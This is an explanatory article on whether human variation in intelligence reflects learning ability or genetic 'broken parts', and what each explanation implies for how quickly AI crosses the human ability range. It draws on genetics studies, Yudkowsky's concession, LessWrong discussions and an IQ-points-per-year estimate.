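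Rare faults may matter more at the bottom of the range, at least in early childhood. In a study of 6,495 British children, Malawsky and colleagues found that at age four the association between damaging variants and IQ was 3.9 times as strong near the bottom of the IQ distribution as near the top. By age 16, the researchers could no longer detect this difference. They suggest that some children recover from early health problems, or that the developing brain partly compensates for the damage, whereas a widget machine can't repair itself.

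The effects of different genetic variants also mostly add up. Chen and colleagues found that a damaging variant lowered education and reasoning scores by about the same amount whether a person's common variants were favorable or unfavorable. *Evidence for the additivity of rare and common variant burden* describes the same pattern in people with intellectual disability. In Barnett's thought experiment, one broken part can stop a machine however good its other parts are, but most genetic differences in ability seem to work more like many small reductions in speed that add up.

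The 1 percent figure leaves out rare variants outside the protein-coding parts of genes. Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, used whole genomes from 347,630 people to estimate heritability, the share of variation that genetic differences account for. Across 34 traits, variants outside the coding regions accounted for 79 percent of the contribution from rare variants. Rare variants made up about 43 percent of the estimated heritability of education, the highest share of any trait. We would expect a high share if selection keeps removing harmful variants before they become common, but education also depends on much besides ability.

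The total genetic contribution to intelligence is still disputed. Wainschtein and colleagues put the heritability of the reasoning score at 33 percent. The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* points out that the estimates for education and reasoning fell substantially when the researchers adjusted for ancestry and geography, and that nobody knows whether the adjustment was too small or too large. Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* describes the opposite criticism, that the test was short and unreliable and that correcting for this would raise the figure to about 55 percent.

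Common variants also may not count as faults, since they are ordinary differences that many healthy people share. If they do, Barnett's person without faults would need the better version of every one. With only 100 such variants and an even chance of getting the better version of each, the chance of getting all 100 would be about one in 10³⁰.

Zhu, Simons and colleagues (2026) support part of Grace's argument in *Genetic architectures of brain-related traits are shaped by strong selective constraints*. They estimate that mutations in about 1.3 percent of the genome can affect a typical brain-related trait, compared with 0.3 percent for other traits, and that selection acts more strongly against the variants involved. But in their model, a new mutation is as likely to raise a trait as to lower it, and selection works against it either way, partly because most variants affect several traits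 at once. So a variant could raise someone's test scores and still be harmful in other ways. Grace's balance between mutation and selection would still produce variation in ability, but many of the variants responsible would not be broken parts in Barnett's sense.

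## What the two explanations imply for how fast AI crosses the human range

In *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, Barnett doesn't explain why he finds the implications for a more continuous takeoff "non-obvious". The reasons given here are a reconstruction, and he may have had others in mind.

### Why the implications are unclear

The first explanation weakens Grace's evidence, because most of her crossing times come from games, where results measure competence. Programs could take decades to cross the human range of competence even if people hardly differed in learning ability. The chess figures also can't show how long AI would take to get from a slow student's learning ability to a quick student's, because most of those programs chose moves using rules that people had written.

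The second explanation weakens the narrow-range argument. If similar brains can perform very differently, their similarity no longer shows that turning a weak AI into a strong one takes little engineering effort. This removes some of Grace's evidence for a long crossing time and one of Yudkowsky's reasons to expect a short one.

What AI can do to the world depends on its competence, so Grace may have measured the right thing whatever causes people to differ. The second explanation doesn't show that improving a weak AI takes a lot of effort. A weak AI could resemble Grace's broken rocket car, which needs only a quick repair, or an early car that still needs most of the design work, and developers couldn't tell which from its test scores.

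*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* uses human variation to make a case for sudden progress. It argues that Einstein was roughly a great physics professor with a slightly luckier draw of the brain's settings, so small changes near genius level could bring large gains, at least for some designs. But the genetic evidence suggests that a "slightly luckier draw" may consist of a great many small differences whose effects mostly add together. Developers would have to find the equivalent changes for a machine, and Einstein's existence doesn't show how long that would take.

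### Learning tasks one at a time or learning in general

Barnett writes that when people talk about AI becoming more advanced, they mostly mean which tasks computers can learn and how quickly. How long AI takes to cross the human range may depend on how general that learning is.

If developers have to gather new data and do new engineering for every task, AI would cross the human range separately in each one. Grace's figures would then be a reasonable guide to how long each crossing takes, although more money or better chips could shorten it. AI would overtake people in some kinds of work long before it did in others.

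Suppose developers build an AI that learns any task about as well as a slow human learner but runs 100 times as fast as a person. In the earlier made-up example, the faster learner reached a skill of 130 after 10,000 hours of practice. An AI with the slower learner's rate of 1 would need 130², or 16,900 hours, to match that. At 100 times human speed, it would finish in 169 hours, or about a week. Developers could then copy the trained AI, and the copies would not need to practice.

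In this example the AI crosses most of the range in competence within a week, although its learning ability never rises above the bottom of the human range. So a wide human range doesn't guarantee a long crossing time. The example assumes that practice can run at any speed, which is true of chess but not of a clinical trial, where the learner has to wait for patients to respond. It also leaves out the time needed to build such a learner, and people had worked on Go programs for decades before AlphaGo.

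A LessWrong commenter drew an imperfect analogy between today's language models and the Go programs that preceded AlphaGo. Those programs relied on human games and rules of thumb, and weren't much worse than people. If the analogy holds, AI might cross part of the human range slowly with current methods, then the rest quickly with a better way of learning.

### Reception in the takeoff debate

Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, covered Barnett's essay in November 2019. Flo, who wrote the summary, was glad that Barnett had highlighted a distinction people often ignore when debating AI progress. Flo also wanted someone to explore what the broken-parts explanation implies about how much humans vary compared with arbitrary intelligences, which Barnett had left open.

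The essay seems to have had little influence on later arguments about takeoff. The forum pages listed as linking to it are Pace's original question, the newsletter, and reviews, polls and a voting thread that each cover many posts. Barnett didn't use the distinction in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), another of his essays from that period.

Barnett defines a continuous takeoff as one in which AI develops roughly as past progress would lead people to expect, without any single project suddenly getting far ahead of all earlier ones. Such a takeoff can still be fast. His example is GANs, a family of image generators that went from poor black-and-white faces in 2014 to nearly photorealistic ones by late 2018 through small improvements. He thinks the time from human-level AI to superintelligence matters less than whether one project suddenly gets far ahead, because people can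 deal with many problems as they arise if each system is only slightly better than the last.

AI could therefore cross the human range quickly without a discontinuity. This may be another reason Barnett hesitated, since his remark was about *continuous* takeoff, while Grace's crossing times measure duration.

### Yudkowsky's concession

In 2025 a Twitter user wrote that recent years had shown Yudkowsky's scale to be "completely wrong" in placing the village idiot so close to Einstein. Yudkowsky agreed that he had "underestimated this distance", partly out of youthful idealism. But he added that the distance was less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year journey, or about five years. He also said that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI had released about a year earlier, in 2024.

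Neither number measures the full time AI takes to cross the human range, because AI had not reached Einstein's level when Yudkowsky wrote. Five years is fast compared with 75, but in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had described a fast jump in AI ability as taking weeks or hours, not years or decades.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, started a discussion of Yudkowsky's concession on LessWrong. He had long considered the claim about the village idiot and Einstein the most obvious thing Yudkowsky and his colleagues got wrong about AI. A commenter objected that the 2008 diagram was about how much room there is above Einstein, which recent progress hadn't tested. Shlegeris agreed that he had misread it. Yudkowsky then told Shlegeris that he hadn't misread it, because the mistake Yudkowsky was admitting concerned how long AI would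 take to get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's. Yudkowsky has not given up the claim about room above humans.

Another commenter suggested that performance depends on both intelligence and knowledge, and that language models make up for mediocre intelligence with enormous knowledge. This is close to Barnett's distinction between learning ability and competence. The commenter thought that adding knowledge improves performance less than adding intelligence, which would explain why AI was crossing the human range more slowly than expected. On this view, small differences between brains could still separate an average person from a genius.

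The commenter's evidence was that language models have low sample efficiency, needing far more data over their whole training than people do to reach a given level. Someone else noted that a person also improves much more from 1,000 games of chess or Go than a program does. In reply, someone pointed out that developers have had little reason to fix this, because a program can easily generate more games by playing against itself. Game-playing networks are also roughly 100 times smaller than language models, which are perhaps 10 to 100 times smaller than a human brain, and larger networks generally learn more from the same data. So the low sample efficiency of current programs doesn't show that improving it would be hard.

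Another, more basic objection was that nobody has shown intelligence to be separate from knowledge of how to solve problems. People often fail to transfer a skill from one field to another, and brilliant scientists can hold foolish opinions outside their own subject. If learning ability consists partly of knowledge, Barnett's distinction is less clear than it seems.

Other commenters attributed the slower crossing to how developers train language models. A model learns to imitate ordinary people from internet text, which is plentiful, but examples of outstanding thinking are much harder to collect. A model could therefore reach ordinary human performance quickly and then improve slowly, even if the human range were narrow. AI that learned in some other way might not slow down at the same point.

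A critic of this explanation replied that measured progress showed no such slowdown. The length of tasks that AI could complete had grown steadily, and if anything slightly faster after GPT-4. The response was that the two sides were discussing different processes. Within a single training run, a model goes from random behavior to roughly human performance in months, but progress beyond that level had taken people years of research. Steady growth over several years is compatible with both claims, so it can't show which is right.

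### Single tasks and whole jobs

Progress also looked different depending on the task. One commenter pointed out that the best language models barely reasoned until December 2024, yet eight months later two systems based on such models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The commenter thought AI might reach Einstein's level within a couple of years, and that Yudkowsky's diagram would then look right in hindsight. Someone who had worked at Yudkowsky's institute replied that he had seemed at the time to be making a much stronger claim, that AI would go from being almost useless for intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months.

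One commenter asked whether AI could do a whole job on its own as well as the worst professionals in the field. The commenter guessed that in many fields it couldn't, even if it was better at most of the separate tasks, with therapy and tutoring as likely exceptions. If so, AI had not yet entered the human range in many jobs, and the prediction of a quick crossing was still untested there. Another commenter thought language models were well below the village idiot in many important ways and already far past Einstein in others.

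Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, judges takeoff by economic growth instead. He expected AI to speed up growth enormously some years before the most powerful systems arrived. A commenter saw no effect on world output in 2025 and concluded that takeoff in this sense had not begun, so there was little evidence yet about its speed.

### An estimate in IQ points

In 2026 a LessWrong user estimated how fast AI is moving through the human range in IQ points. The estimate uses a curve that describes both people's answers to IQ questions and AI results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks:

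chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*x* − *d*)))

Here *x* is ability, *d* is the difficulty of the task and *k* is how steeply the chance rises. Raising the chance from 10 to 90 percent takes an increase in ability of about 4.4/*k*.

For a typical IQ question, that increase is about 50 IQ points. For a typical AI benchmark, it is about a tenfold increase in effective training compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The user treated the two increases as equivalent. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, which on that assumption gives about 50 IQ points a year.

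People within three standard deviations of the average have IQs between 55 and 145, a span of 90 points. The time needed to cross it depends heavily on the assumed rate:

| Basis for the rate | IQ points per year | Years to gain 90 points |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the user's range | 100 | 0.9 |
| Central guess | 50 | 1.8 |
| Bottom of the user's range | 25 | 3.6 |
| Scores on IQ tests, 2024 to 2026 | 15 to 20 | 4.5 to 6 |

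The last row comes from a project that tests AI models on IQ questions meant to be absent from their training data. The best scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in the first half of 2026.

The match between IQ questions and benchmarks is a weak point. A commenter objected that test makers choose benchmark tasks that aren't already solved or too easy, so the curves might look similar however fast AI was improving. A better study would measure how quickly different models learn to solve individual IQ questions as their training compute increases. The commenter knew of no study that had done this properly.

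AI's abilities are also uneven. A model may solve some questions long before a person of similar overall ability would, and others long after, so its total score rises slowly. The user therefore considers 15 to 20 points a year a lower bound. But the questions that are hard for AI are also part of the human range. If crossing the range means doing everything a top performer can do, the slower rate may be the better guide, though an IQ test covers only a small part of what people do.

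The conversion also implies that going from an IQ of 55 to 145 would take about 60 times as much effective compute. Human brains differ far less than that in size and energy use. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* describes a similar puzzle. People differ far more in performance than one would expect from scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and its size, data and compute. The LessWrong user suggests that people may differ in the efficiency of their brains, their training or their genes, which is consistent with both of Barnett's explanations. If so, better designs or training might also take AI across the range with much less than 60 times the compute.
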